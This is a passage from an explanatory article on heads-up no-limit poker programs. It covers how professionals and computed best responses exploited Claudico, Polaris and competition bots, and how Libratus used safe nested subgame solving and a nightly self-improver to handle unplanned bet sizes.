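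But Kim told Ganzfried after the match that the players' own analysis suggested the large bets had been making money while the program was still using them. This is consistent with what Les said, because a bet can be profitable overall and still earn less than it would with better-chosen bluffs, and an opponent often won't hold the right ace. Les called the big bets a good overall strategy and said that the program's river play was hard to face. Polk considered the river play Claudico's strongest part, although he thought that using such large bets without properly accounting for card removal was a significant weakness. The profit Kim reported is weak evidence for the bets, because a few all-in pots could easily have decided whether they came out ahead.

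The developers also noticed the problem during the match, and they knew its cause because they had written the grouping method. Partway through, they removed the largest bets from the river solver's options. Those bets may have been winning chips, and Ganzfried writes that he is still curious how Claudico would have done if it had kept them.

### Limping with weak hands

"Claudico" is Latin for "I limp". Limping means entering the pot before the flop by just matching the big blind, and the program did this with close to 10% of its hands. Poker manuals describe limping as the mark of a bad player, and the professionals noticed right away that Claudico did it.

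According to Business Insider, Les thought Claudico limped with too many bad hands, which gave away when it was weak. If most limped hands are poor, the opponent can raise against limps with almost anything, and the limper must either fold and lose the chips already in the pot or play a bad hand in a bigger pot. The program can avoid this by also limping with enough strong hands, because the opponent will then sometimes raise against a strong hand.

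The other accounts disagree. Ganzfried concluded from talking to the players who had analysed the hands that Claudico had probably profited overall on the hands it limped. *Poker Pros School Computer on No-Limit Texas Hold'em* reports that a preliminary look at the results gave the same impression, and that the players had not seriously exploited the limps. The Business Insider article is also less reliable on the match, since it reports that Les beat Claudico in the end, when in fact he finished more than 80,000 chips behind.

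A profit on limped hands would not prove that limping was right, because raising or folding some of them might have done better. Settling the question would require comparing what the same hands earn when limped, raised and folded, and neither Les nor Ganzfried gives those figures. At least one of the players believed limping was a leak, but the available evidence is somewhat against it.

Claudico's most noticeable habits did not reliably show where it was losing chips. Limps and giant bets stood out because good human players avoid them. The pot-size error was much harder to notice because it often led only to a fold, and a fold looks the same whether or not it is justified.

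### How the lead moved

The players' lead grew more slowly as the match went on. It should have grown faster if they had steadily found more leaks in an unchanging program.

Reports from around the halfway point differ on the size of the players' lead. Crowe (2015), in *Human Pros Dominating Poker AI*, gives 626,892 chips after 42,100 hands. Card Player's *Poker Pros Dominating In Human Vs. Machine Match* gives 458,902 after the seventh day, when less than half of the hands had been played. By Crowe's figure, the players won about 149 mbb/hand up to that point and about 28 mbb/hand afterwards. By Card Player's, they won at least 115 mbb/hand up to that point and at most 68 mbb/hand afterwards. The lead changed little towards the end. It was 680,450 chips after 61,000 hands (Card Player, *Poker Pros Extend Lead In Match Against Claudico*) and 737,244 with fewer than 6,000 hands left (Card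 Player, *Poker Pros Still Crushing Top Poker Bot Going Into Last Day*). The players lost about 4,500 chips over the remaining hands.

Sandholm said that he and the players thought Claudico had played much better in the second half. The extra computing time, the revised modules or the removal of the largest bets could explain an improvement, although Ganzfried does not say on which day the largest bets were removed. The players were also tired by the end, after playing up to twelve hours a day for two weeks and often analyzing hands in the evening. Luck could also account for much of the change, since it could not be ruled out at the 95% level as the explanation for the entire margin.

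Polk's losses after the first week may have come from the cards rather than from a change in Claudico. *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI* (Crowe, 2015) reports that Polk was 400,368 chips ahead after that week, and that Claudico then switched strategy and cut his lead nearly in half. Over the same period, Les recovered from 228,066 behind to finish 80,482 behind, which the article presents as his own success against the program. But Polk and Les were partners playing mirrored cards. Polk's total fell by about 187,000 while Les's rose by about 148,000, and a run of deals that favoured Les's side would have produced opposite swings like these. Together, the two lost only about 39,000 chips after the first week.

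Li and Kim did better later in the match. Card Player's standings after the seventh day had them a combined 286,000 or so chips ahead, and they finished almost 600,000 ahead. They were playing the same revised program as Polk and Les, so if the revisions closed the leaks the professionals were using, this did not obviously hurt Li and Kim's results.

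## What computed opponents found in poker programs up to 2016

The four professionals won about 92 mbb/hand from Claudico, but the match could not show how much a perfect opponent would have won. Researchers can calculate that amount exactly in limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of every bet. They did so for Polaris, a University of Alberta program that had played two matches against professionals. A perfect opponent, called a best response, would have won around three times as much as the professionals could plausibly have been winning, and possibly far more. No-limit hold'em is too large for the exact calculation, so Lisý and Bowling approximated the best response. Their approximation won thousands of mbb/hand from leading programs.

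### Polaris against professionals

In July 2007 Polaris played Phil Laak and Ali Eslami in Vancouver over four sessions of 500 hands per player. The organisers mirrored the cards between the two players, as in the Claudico match, and a side had to finish more than 25 big blinds ahead to win a session. According to the Computer Poker Research Group's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship*, the players drew the first session, lost the second and won the last two. They finished $395 ahead over 3,990 hands with a $10 big blind, or about 10 mbb/hand.

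The order of these results suggests that the players learned how to beat the program. Both of their wins came on the second day, after they had spent a night discussing strategy (Polson, 2007, *Laak, Eslami conquer pokerbot*). The first and last sessions can be compared directly because Polaris used the same strategy in both. The players knew this, since the developers had agreed to name each strategy and announce it at the start of a session. Laak and Eslami lost 7 mbb/hand to that strategy in the first session and won 57 mbb/hand in the last.

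Johanson (2016), who helped to build Polaris, recalculated the results in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* with much of the luck removed. The method replaces each hand's result with the average result over all the cards Polaris could have held while betting the same way, and corrects for how favourable the deals were. By this measure, Polaris was ahead by 47 mbb/hand in the first session and by 65 in the last. The margin of error for each session is around 50 mbb/hand, so the players may still have improved a little, but the turnaround in the score looks like luck.

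Seven limit hold'em specialists played Polaris in the 2008 match, including Matt Hawrilenko, whom other professionals widely regarded as the world's best heads-up limit player. Polaris won three of the six sessions, lost two and drew one. The results in the Computer Poker Research Group's *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition* add up to a lead for Polaris of 195 big blinds over 6,000 hands, or about 32 mbb/hand. This time the program switched among five strategies during a session, depending on which seemed to suit the opponent. Harris (2008) writes in *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch* that this made it harder for the players to adjust or to compare notes between sessions.

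No session in either year had a statistically significant score before the correction for luck. Johanson gives a standard deviation of about 1,800 mbb/hand for a mirrored deal, which implies a 95% margin of error of about 79 mbb/hand for the whole 2007 match and 64 for the 2008 match. Given the scores and these margins, the players' true advantage was unlikely to be more than about 90 mbb/hand in 2007 or 32 in 2008.

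### What a best response wins from Polaris

Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, worked out how much a perfect opponent, called a best response, would have won against a program. The calculation works backwards from the end of a hand. At each possible ending, the program's strategy gives the probability that the program got there with each pair of cards, and these probabilities determine the average result for every hand the opponent might hold. At each of the opponent's earlier decisions, the calculation keeps the most profitable action for each of those hands. At the program's decisions and at each deal of the cards, it adds up the results of all the branches. The figure for the start of the hand is what the best response wins.

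Limit hold'em has about 9.2 × 10^17 possible states, so visiting each one would take ten years at three billion a second. The biggest speedup was possible because a program cannot see its opponent's cards. It plays a pair of nines the same way whichever of the 1,326 possible two-card hands the opponent holds, so the calculation can look up that play once for all of them. Johanson and colleagues estimated that this made the work about 110 times faster. Treating equivalent suits as identical made the tree of situations another 21.5 times smaller. With these and other speedups, the calculation needed 76 processor-days, or just over a day on 72 processors.

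The five strategies that Polaris used in 2008 were exploitable for between 227 and 264 mbb/hand. Bowling and colleagues give a figure of 276 for the 2007 version. Even at the top of the ranges above, the professionals won at about a third of the maximum possible rate in 2007 and about a seventh in 2008.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the players. Their scores include losses from their own mistakes, so they may have won more from Polaris's leaks than the totals suggest. They also had little time to search for leaks, since nobody played more than 1,500 hands of the 2008 match, whereas a best response is computed from the program's complete strategy. Johanson and colleagues measured the least exploitable program from the 2010 computer competition at 135 mbb/hand, and thought that an opponent who did not already know its complete strategy was unlikely to win even that much.

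The players' impressions were not a good guide to exploitability either. In 2007 Laak and Eslami found one aggressive strategy much harder to play against than the strategy Polaris used in the first and last sessions. The developers had created the aggressive strategy through self-play with altered payoffs, so it was designed for a slightly different game. When Johanson and colleagues measured the 2008 versions of the two strategies, they were almost equally exploitable, the aggressive one for 227 mbb/hand and the other for 235.

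Matches between programs were just as poor a guide to exploitability. Rockhopper, which won the 2010 competition, was exploitable for 300 mbb/hand. A version of the University of Alberta's Hyperborean was exploitable for 135 and lost to Rockhopper by only 3. PULPO was exploitable for 399 and lost to Rockhopper by 9. Bowling and colleagues found that the 2009 version of Hyperborean lost slightly less to their near-perfect program Cepheus than the 2008 version did, even though its exploitability had risen from 267 to 441 mbb/hand.

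More self-play did not reliably make a program harder to exploit. In two tests by Johanson and colleagues, exploitability in the full game fell quickly at first and then slowly rose, even though the strategy was still getting closer to an equilibrium of its abstraction, the simplified game it trained on. If the same happens in no-limit, the extra computing that refined Claudico's blueprint during the 2015 match may not have made the program any harder to exploit.

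Once developers could measure exploitability in limit hold'em, they could see whether a change had made a program less exploitable. The lowest exploitability among the competition programs Johanson measured fell from 135 mbb/hand in 2010 to 91 in 2012. Developers of no-limit programs had no such measure and judged their work mainly by matches against other programs.

### How local best response picks an action

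Lisý and Bowling wrote an opponent for no-limit that decides one action at a time instead of computing an exact best response. They called it local best response. Like a true best response, it can look up how the program would play any hand, but it cannot see the program's cards.

At the start of a hand, the computed opponent treats every pair of cards that the program could hold as equally likely. Each time the program acts, the computed opponent multiplies the probability of each pair by the probability that the program would take that action with those cards, then rescales the results to add to one. This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence. Professionals make a rough version of the same estimate, but they have to guess how their opponent plays each hand.

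When it is local best response's turn, it compares the average profit from each available action, counting a fold as zero. Let *P* be the pot, *c* the cost of calling, and *w* the chance that its hand would win if both players showed their cards at the end. To find *w*, it goes through every possible way of dealing the remaining public cards. A call (or a check, if *c* is zero) is then worth

*wP* − (1 − *w*)*c*.

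For a bet or raise of *a* chips on top of any call, it first looks up how often the program would fold each of its possible hands. This gives an overall probability of folding, *F*, and a new set of probabilities for the hands that would stay in. Its chance of winning against those hands is *w*′, which is usually lower than *w*. The bet is worth

*FP* + (1 − *F*)[*w*′(*P* + *a*) − (1 − *w*′)(*c* + *a*)].

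Both formulas assume that nobody bets again. Local best response takes the action with the highest value, or folds if no action is worth more than zero. It uses the assumption only to compare its options, and if the hand continues, it repeats the calculation at its next turn.

Suppose the river card is out, the pot holds 1,000 chips and each player has 19,500 left. Before the program acts, its hand is strong with probability 30%, middling with probability 40% and weak with probability 30%. The program then checks, which it does with 20% of strong hands, 90% of middling ones and 60% of weak ones. Multiplying each hand type's probability by its checking rate gives 0.06, 0.36 and 0.18. Dividing each by their total, 0.60, gives the revised probabilities: 10% strong, 60% middling and 30% weak.

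Local best response holds a hand that beats only the program's weak hands, so checking wins an average of 30% of the pot, or 300 chips. Suppose the program would fold every weak hand to any bet and never fold a strong one. It would fold a third of its middling hands to a bet of 500 chips, two-thirds to a bet of 1,000 and all of them to an all-in bet. Any bet by local best response is then a pure bluff, because every hand that calls beats its own.

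| Action | Chance that the program folds | Average profit in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Check | – | 300 |
| Bet 500 | 50% | 250 |
| Bet 1,000 | 70% | 400 |
| Bet 19,500 (all-in) | 90% | −1,050 |

Local best response bluffs by betting 1,000. Betting and checking would be worth the same if the program folded 65% of the time, but it folds more often than that, so the bluff is better. A human opponent could profit from the same bluff, but would have to estimate which hands the program is likely to hold and how often it folds each one.

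Local best response's average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability, apart from sampling error. It plays by the ordinary rules against a fixed strategy, and no opponent can win more on average from that strategy than an exact best response does. If local best response misjudges the value of a bet, it wins less than it could have, so its mistakes can only make the program look less exploitable.

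A test against a program that always calls shows how large those mistakes can be. The best response is to wait for all five public cards and then go all-in with any hand that is more likely than not to be ahead. With stacks of 200 big blinds, this wins about 50,000 mbb/hand. Local best response won only 34,000, because it went all-in as soon as it was the favourite and sometimes lost its advantage when more cards came. When Lisý and Bowling made it check or call until the turn, it won 49,000.

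### Over 3,000 mbb/hand from every competition program

Lisý and Bowling tested four no-limit programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition: the 2013 and 2014 versions of Hyperborean, and Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. Each result is an average over 100,000 hands, with mirrored cards to reduce the effect of luck. The table gives local best response's winnings in mbb/hand, with 95% margins of error between 47 and 163. In the rows marked "turn and river", local best response only checked or called on the first two rounds.

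| Actions allowed | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only, all rounds | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Also pot-sized and all-in bets, turn and river | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| The program's own bet sizes, turn and river | 4,743 | 4,789 | not tested | not tested |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| 56 bet sizes, turn and river | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

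Every program lost more than 3,000 mbb/hand in at least one test, over four times what a player loses by always folding. Yet the winning margin was less than 24 mbb/hand in each match among the top three programs of 2016. Slumbot beat Act1, although local best response won more from Slumbot than from Act1.

*Supplementary Materials for DeepStack*, the appendix to the paper by Moravčík and colleagues, puts the gap in exploitability between Slumbot and Act1 at 1,300 mbb/hand. That figure is too precise, because the best results were 4,020 against Slumbot and 3,302 against Act1, a difference of only 718, and both are lower bounds that may fall short of the true values by different amounts.

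Local best response won most when it waited to bet. With all 56 bet sizes available from the start, it won 619 mbb/hand from the 2013 Hyperborean, compared with 5,062 when it didn't bet until the turn. Early bets often made the program fold while the pot was small. Waiting let the program put in more chips and gave local best response time to narrow down the program's possible hands. Local best response also won more from Slumbot with only pot-sized and all-in bets than with all 56 sizes, because a bet that looks best one action ahead can spoil a better chance later.

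### Grouped cards and missing bet sizes

An opponent that uses only the bet sizes in a program's abstraction never triggers action translation. Because recent programs had nearly reached equilibrium within their abstractions, almost everything they lost to such an opponent must have come from grouping cards.

The 2014 Hyperborean lost 4,789 mbb/hand in this test, and local best response won no more when it could use 56 sizes. The other sizes raised the 2013 version's loss from 4,743 to 5,062, so they accounted for only about 6% of the total. Lisý and Bowling did not know the exact bet sizes in Slumbot's and Act1's abstractions, but pot-sized and all-in bets were nearly always among them. Slumbot lost most when local best response used only those two. Act1's loss rose from 2,597 to 3,302 with 56 sizes, but most of that loss probably still came from how it handled its cards.

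Grouping different hands together can lose a program many chips. Suppose an opponent bets 1,000 chips into a pot of 1,000, so the program must win one time in three for a call to break even. The program has put two equally common hands into the same group. One wins 50% of the time against the hands the opponent bets, and the other wins 20%. Together they win 35%, so the program calls with both, and each call with the worse hand loses 400 chips on average. Local best response can calculate when the program is likely to have the worse hand and bet accordingly.

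A human opponent would find this leak very hard to see. If the program calls and shows the worse hand, the opponent sees only one loose call. To recognise a pattern, the opponent would have to notice similar calls on other boards where the algorithm had made a similar grouping. The professionals who played Claudico concentrated on bet sizes. Against the programs that Lisý and Bowling tested, that approach would have missed most of the losses that local best response found.

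The local best response tests may still understate the damage from unusual bets. Local best response cannot plan a two-step trick, such as betting only to make the program misjudge the pot size and then exploiting that error on the next round. In the tests where it won most, it also made no bets before the turn, although both of Claudico's documented misreadings began on earlier rounds.

### A program that did not group its cards

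Another program did not group cards. Because it treated every hand separately, its abstraction allowed only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and go all-in. It also played a smaller game, with stacks of 100 big blinds instead of 200. Even so, computing the strategy took about 14 processor-years and storing it took almost two terabytes, according to *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack*.

This program was hard to exploit for an opponent limited to the same four actions. Lisý and Bowling could calculate a full best response for this restricted game, and it won only 90 mbb/hand. Local best response won 2,403 mbb/hand when it could use 56 bet sizes on the turn and river. It still won 1,849 with only five sizes: the smallest legal bet, two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in.

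The program used a fixed rule to translate each bet to a size in its abstraction. When Lisý and Bowling had it choose between sizes at random instead, its loss fell from 2,403 to 1,981 mbb/hand. That drop is larger than the second figure's margin of error of 224, so the random rule helped, but the program still lost more than twice as much as it would have by always folding.

Missing bet sizes alone can therefore be a very large leak. They added little to the losses of the competition programs partly because those programs allowed more sizes, though they had to group cards more coarsely to do so. Lisý and Bowling concluded that approaching equilibrium in the full no-limit game would probably take a substantially different approach.

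### What local best response cannot detect

Local best response lost 536 mbb/hand to the same program when it could use only the program's own bet sizes, even though a full best response won 90 mbb/hand under the same restriction. Local best response can therefore miss leaks, although a win proves that they exist. So DeepStack may still have leaks, even though it beat local best response in every setting tested.

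The method also needs far more access to the program than an opponent at the table has. For each bet it evaluates, it needs the program's response with every hand the program might hold. With 56 bet sizes, one hand can take up to about 74,000 times as much computation as an ordinary hand. Lisý and Bowling could run the tests because they had Hyperborean from their own university and the developers of Slumbot and Act1 supplied their programs and helped connect them.

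They did not test Claudico, so their results cannot show how much the professionals missed in it. Its river solver may have removed some of the errors that made the other programs lose so much.

The 2016 champion, Carnegie Mellon's Baby Tartanian8, is missing too. Lisý and Bowling asked its developers to take part, but they could not do so before the paper's deadline. The program always chose the same action in a given situation, instead of mixing several, to fit within the competition's limit on disk space. Lisý and Bowling expected this to make it highly exploitable, even though no other program had beaten it.

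## How Libratus handled unplanned bet sizes, during a hand and overnight

From the turn onwards, Libratus computed a new strategy after every bet an opponent made, using the exact size of the bet. Before the turn, it normally followed its blueprint and rounded an off-tree bet to a nearby size, much as Claudico had done. Each night of the match, a module called the self-improver computed responses to some of the bet sizes the players had used before the flop and added them to the blueprint. Neither the recomputed strategies nor the nightly additions normally covered off-tree bets on the flop.

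### What the blueprint was for

Brown and Sandholm put most of the blueprint's detail into the first two rounds, where it treated every hand separately. It grouped hands on the turn and river, but Libratus used that part only to estimate how many chips each hand would be worth if play got that far, never to choose its actions. Card grouping had caused most of the losses that local best response found in competition programs. In Libratus, grouping could still distort the estimates, but it did not force the program to play two different hands the same way.

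Most of the bet sizes in the blueprint were ones that earlier top programs had often used, but an optimisation algorithm chose the sizes for the first few actions. Brown and Sandholm report in *Libratus*, a short paper accompanying a demonstration of the program, that the abstraction contained more bet sizes for the opponent than for Libratus itself. This was a sensible use of limited memory, because the program never bets a size missing from its own list but has to round when the opponent bets a size missing from theirs.

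Libratus began solving during a hand at the start of the turn, or earlier if no more bets or raises were possible. In practice, it started earlier when an opponent had gone all-in and it only had to call or fold. Sandholm's *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* gives a looser rule, that solving starts on any round where the pot is large enough. Claudico's two documented misreadings apparently both ended in folds at points like these, where Libratus would have used the real pot.

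### Why the end of a hand cannot be solved alone

Claudico had already re-solved the river using the actual pot size, but its solver assumed that the opponent had followed the blueprint strategy until then. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a small coin game to show how badly this assumption can fail.

One player, the holder, sees whether a coin has landed heads or tails. The holder can either sell the coin, which earns 50 cents if it is heads and loses 50 cents if it is tails, or play, in which case the other player has to guess how it landed. The holder wins a dollar if the guess is wrong and loses a dollar if it is right. The table shows the most the holder can earn against four ways of guessing.

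| Guesser picks heads | Holder's best result with heads | Holder's best result with tails | Holder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | sell, +$0.50 | play, +$1.00 | $0.75 |
| half the time | sell, +$0.50 | play, $0.00 | $0.25 |
| a quarter of the time | sell or play, +$0.50 | sell or play, −$0.50 | $0.00 |
| never | play, +$1.00 | sell, −$0.50 | $0.25 |

The guesser should pick heads a quarter of the time. If tails were the side that sold for a profit, the guesser should pick heads three-quarters of the time, even though the guessing part of the game would be the same. The best guessing strategy depends on what the holder could have earned by selling, so nobody can work it out from the guessing part alone.

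Suppose the guesser starts from a poor blueprint, in which the holder plays three-quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. If the holder follows it, 60% of the coins that reach the guesser are heads, and the best guess is always heads. But a holder who notices this can sell every heads and play every tails, and average 75 cents. In the blueprint, the guesser sometimes gave up without guessing, and that strategy would have conceded only 50 cents. Solving the guessing part on its own, which researchers call unsafe subgame solving, therefore made the guesser's strategy worse.

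### Giving the opponent a way out

Libratus avoided the assumption by adding a decision to the start of the subgame, which is the rest of the hand. Suppose an opponent bets 730 chips into a pot of 1,000 on the turn, and the program's plan covers only a check, a bet of 500 and a bet of 1,000. The program builds a subgame that begins immediately after the bet of 730. Before the subgame starts, an imaginary opponent receives random hole cards and may either enter the subgame or take a fixed payoff and stop. That payoff is the program's estimate of what those cards would have earned from the best action in the plan.

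In an invented example, a weak hand would have earned 150 chips on average from its best planned action. If the program's reply to the 730 bet allowed that hand to earn 200, the imaginary opponent would enter the subgame with it every time. The solver would then adjust the reply, perhaps by calling more often, until entering was worth no more than 150. It has to do this for every hand at once, so it can't deter the weak hands by calling so often that the strong ones earn more than their own fixed payoffs. If the solver succeeds, no hand gains from the unplanned bet size.

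The solver needs only the probabilities of Libratus's own hands, which it can calculate from the program's strategy, so it doesn't have to guess which hands the opponent would bet 730 with. If the opponent bets again, Libratus repeats the procedure, taking the new fixed payoffs from the solution it has just computed. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving.

The fixed payoffs also accounted for mistakes the opponent must have made earlier in the hand. For example, a player should immediately fold a seven and a two of different suits, the worst starting hand, so an opponent who still holds it on the turn has already given up chips by playing it. Earlier safe methods guarded against that hand as carefully as any other. Libratus increased the hand's fixed payoff by the size of the mistake, which let the solver concentrate on hands a good opponent might have. The opponent could win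 back at most what the mistake had cost.

Noam Brown estimated that Libratus's solver needed about 1,000 times as much computing as Claudico's river solver, according to Pempus's interview with him soon after the match, *Poker Bot That Dominated Humans In Heads-Up Could Soon Win At Six-Max*. Libratus's solver started on the turn, so it had to allow for almost 50 possible river cards, and it also treated every hand separately. It could therefore distinguish a flush draw with the ace from one without it, while Claudico, which grouped hands together, could not. Libratus ran 1,000 rounds of calculation for pots of up to 1,600 chips and 1,900 rounds for larger pots, and took 13 seconds per hand on average.

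### How large the error can be

The method depends on the accuracy of the fixed payoffs, which are only estimates. In the coin game, the correct estimates are 50 cents for a holder with heads and minus 50 cents for one with tails. For playing to be worth no more than these amounts, the guesser has to pick heads exactly a quarter of the time, which is the right answer. If the estimate for tails is instead 20 cents too high, at minus 30 cents, the solver picks heads 30% of the time, and the holder can average 5 cents instead of nothing.

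Brown and Sandholm prove a limit on this kind of damage. For each hand *h* the opponent might hold, let *v*(*h*) be the estimated payoff and *u*(*h*) the most the hand can earn by entering the subgame. The difference *v*(*h*) − *u*(*h*) is the hand's margin. Their theorem covers a solver that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. Let *σ** be the least exploitable strategy that anyone could get by changing the program's play only in the subgames, and let *σ*′ be the strategy that the solver produces. If every estimate is within Δ of what the hand could really earn against *σ**, then

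exploitability of *σ*′ ≤ exploitability of *σ** + 2Δ.

The factor of two comes from counting the estimation error twice. Against *σ**, no hand can earn more than Δ above its estimate, so every margin is at least −Δ. The solver's smallest margin is at least as large, so no hand earns more than Δ above its estimate against *σ*′ either. The estimate may also be Δ too high, which brings the total to 2Δ. In the coin example, Δ is 20 cents, so the bound is 40 cents, well above the actual loss of 5 cents.

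Some evidence suggests that a crude blueprint can produce good estimates. Brown and Sandholm solved a two-round form of hold'em in which one player should win about 37 mbb/hand under perfect play. An abstraction 0.02% of the size of that game gave a strategy for the other player that was exploitable for 112 mbb/hand. But the same abstraction estimated the game's value at 35 mbb/hand, about 2 below the true value.

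The theorem gives only limited protection. It compares the program with the best strategy that changes only the subgames, so any leak in the first two rounds remains. It also assumes that the solver finds the largest possible smallest margin. This is certain only if the subgame has no abstraction, but Libratus's subgames still allowed only some bet sizes. Nobody knows Δ for the full game, either. Earlier methods guaranteed a strategy no more exploitable than the blueprint by using cautious upper limits instead of estimates. Brown and Sandholm gave up that guarantee because the cautious versions played worse in practice.

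### One unsafe step

When a hand first reached the turn, Libratus used unsafe solving, which assumed that both sides had followed the blueprint until then. It used safe solving for every later bet in the hand. Libratus started with unsafe solving to save storage, because that method needed only the strategy for the first two rounds. Safe solving at that point would have needed a stored value for every hand in every situation on the turn, making the blueprint about 50 times larger.

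In principle, this left Libratus with the same weakness as Claudico's river solver against an opponent who played the first two rounds very differently from the blueprint. The later safe solving could carry forward some of the error in the first solution, because it took its fixed payoffs from that solution.

Tests in smaller games suggest that the weakness was probably minor but could have been serious. The closest match to Libratus's situation is a three-round game in which the program solved the rest of the hand once, as soon as the turn card came. Exploitability fell from 346 mbb/hand to 79 with unsafe solving and 73 with safe solving. But in a two-round game with a fairly detailed blueprint, unsafe solving raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb/hand, while safe solving cut it to about 10. When Brown and Sandholm tested the same two-round game with much coarser card groups, unsafe solving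 helped a great deal. A better blueprint does not make unsafe solving more reliable.

### Testing nested solving against translation

Brown and Sandholm compared nested solving with action translation in a version of hold'em that ends after the flop, which is small enough to calculate an exact best response. Players could bet half, three-quarters or all of the pot, with at most one bet before the flop and three on it. Brown and Sandholm then removed the three-quarter bet from one player's abstraction and calculated how much an opponent who could still make that bet would be able to win. They did not group cards, so the missing bet was the only cause of error.

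| How the program answered the missing bet | Exploitability (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|
| Pseudo-harmonic translation | 1,465 |
| Unsafe solving, starting from before the bet | 148 |
| Safe solving, starting from before the bet | 149 |
| Safe solving, starting from after the bet | 122 |
| The same, allowing for the opponent's earlier mistakes | 119 |

The pseudo-harmonic formula treats a three-quarter-pot bet as a half-pot bet 43% of the time and as a full-pot bet 57% of the time. In the simple bluffing game, this gives exactly the right calling frequency. But leaving out that one size still made the program exploitable for 1,465 mbb/hand, even though the gap between the neighboring sizes was narrow. The opponent could bet the missing size again later in the hand, while the program was still playing as if the pot were a different size.

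Most of the improvement came from responding to the exact bet size, since even unsafe solving cut the loss by nine-tenths. Making the solving safe and allowing for earlier mistakes removed only about another 30 mbb/hand. The figure of 119 is not an estimate for Libratus, because the opponent in this test had only three bet sizes and a real opponent has thousands.

In the full game, Brown and Sandholm could test Libratus only by playing it against other programs, and they used Baby Tartanian8, their 2016 champion. The blueprint alone lost by 8 ± 15 mbb/hand. With nested solving, Libratus won by 59 ± 28 when it used only bet sizes in Baby Tartanian8's abstraction, and by 63 ± 28 when it used its full range of sizes. Bet sizes outside that abstraction therefore added little or nothing. Most of the gain must have come from playing the turn and river more precisely, treating every hand separately.

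### Bet sizes that changed from hand to hand

Libratus also varied its own bets. When it first solved a subgame in a hand, it raised or lowered all its bet sizes by a random percentage between 0 and 8, and used the adjusted sizes until the hand ended. A pot-sized bet of 1,000 chips could become anything from 920 to 1,080. Brown and Sandholm write that this forced opponents to keep adapting to new sizes and strategies.

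They did not measure the effect, and in theory it should be small. A player facing a 1,000-chip bet into a 1,000-chip pot needs to win 33.3% of the time to justify a call. For a bet of 920 chips the figure is 32.4%, and for 1,080 it is 34.2%. The change would hardly affect what a good player should do with most hands, but it would have made record-keeping harder, because two hands with the same cards and actions would rarely have exactly the same bets. Players could still get around this by grouping all bets close to the size of the pot.

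### What stayed open before the turn

On the first two betting rounds, Libratus still rounded unplanned bets to the nearest size in its abstraction. Brown and Sandholm thought solving that early would probably not improve on the blueprint, because the blueprint already treated every hand separately there and a solver would have had to heavily simplify the rest of the hand. They relied on the abstraction having many bet sizes, so that the nearest one was never far away. A year later, *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) described a way to solve only a few moves ahead, which made it practical to respond to exact bet sizes from the start of a hand.

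In his interview with Pempus, Brown gave the example of a player who opens by raising to 2.75 times the big blind. The blueprint had responses to raises of 2, 2.5 and 3 times the big blind, so Libratus would treat the raise as 3 times. Brown called the resulting play pretty good but not as good as an exact response. The developers had known about this weakness before the match and had not expected it to matter much, but Brown said it turned out to be "a fairly substantial hole".

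Rounding before the turn could also affect later play, because Libratus began solving with an estimate of the opponent's hands based on the rounded bet size. It did use the real pot when solving, so it could not make the kind of mistake that led Claudico to fold on the turn.

Libratus did fix another weakness in how Claudico played before the flop. Both programs dropped actions with a low probability in the blueprint, but Claudico did so separately for each hand. Suppose a program limps with 6% of its bad hands and 4% of its good ones. With a cut-off of 5%, it limps only with bad hands, so every limp reveals a bad hand. Libratus dropped an action only if its probability was below the cut-off for every hand. The cut-off was 4% on the first two rounds.

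The developers had seen this problem in Claudico, and Brown told Pempus that raising against its limps had earned the players much of their winning margin in 2015. This contradicts Ganzfried's view that the limps had probably been profitable. Brown gives no figures either, but his account and the known fault in the cut-off make limping look more like a real leak.

### The self-improver

The self-improver dealt with rounding in the first betting round only. Brown told Pempus that it covered bets on the flop as well, but the full paper on Libratus, which came out later and gives more detail, limits it to the first round. If the paper is right, Libratus rounded odd flop bets throughout the match unless they ended the betting. Each evening the module worked as follows:

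1. It pooled the first-round bets that all four players had made that day.
2. It picked out the sizes that the players used often and that were far from any size in the abstraction.
3. It chose three sizes to work on.
4. A supercomputer solved the part of the game that follows each of those bets overnight.
5. In the morning, Libratus added the solutions that had come reasonably close to converging to its blueprint.

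The limit was three because that was how many sizes the available computers could usually solve to reasonable accuracy in a day. Solving each size used 196 of the supercomputer's linked machines. According to Brown and Sandholm, the self-improver used about 3 million core-hours in all, as much as Libratus used for all its solving during hands.

The module chose two of the three sizes by scoring the gaps in the abstraction. A gap lies between two neighbouring sizes *A* and *B*, measured as fractions of the pot. Every time a player bet an amount *x* between them, the score of that gap rose by the distance from *x* to the nearer size:

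min(*x* − *A*, *B* − *x*).

For each of the two gaps with the highest scores, the module then added the size

(*A* + *B* + 2*AB*) / (*A* + *B* + 2).

The pseudo-harmonic formula would treat this bet as *A* half the time and as *B* half the time. The third choice was the size the players had bet most often that day.

This example applies the real scoring rule to invented bets. Suppose the abstraction contains opening raises to 200, 250, 300 and 400 chips. If the dealer first matches the big blind, the pot is 200, so these raises are 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.5 times the pot.

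| Players raise to | Fraction of the pot | Times used | Distance to nearest known size | Points added | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | 0.625 | 200 | 0.125 | 25 | 200 to 250 |
| 255 | 0.775 | 900 | 0.025 | 22.5 | 250 to 300 |
| 275 | 0.875 | 600 | 0.125 | 75 | 250 to 300 |
| 350 | 1.25 | 400 | 0.25 | 100 | 300 to 400 |

The gap from 300 to 400 scores highest, at 100 points, followed by the gap from 250 to 300 at 97.5 and the gap from 200 to 250 at only 25. The module therefore adds one size in each of the top two gaps, which the formula puts at raises to about 344 and 273 chips. These don't exactly match the players' sizes, but the remaining rounding error is tiny. The third choice is the raise to 255, because the players used it most, even though it was already very close to a known size.

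### With and without a sibling bet

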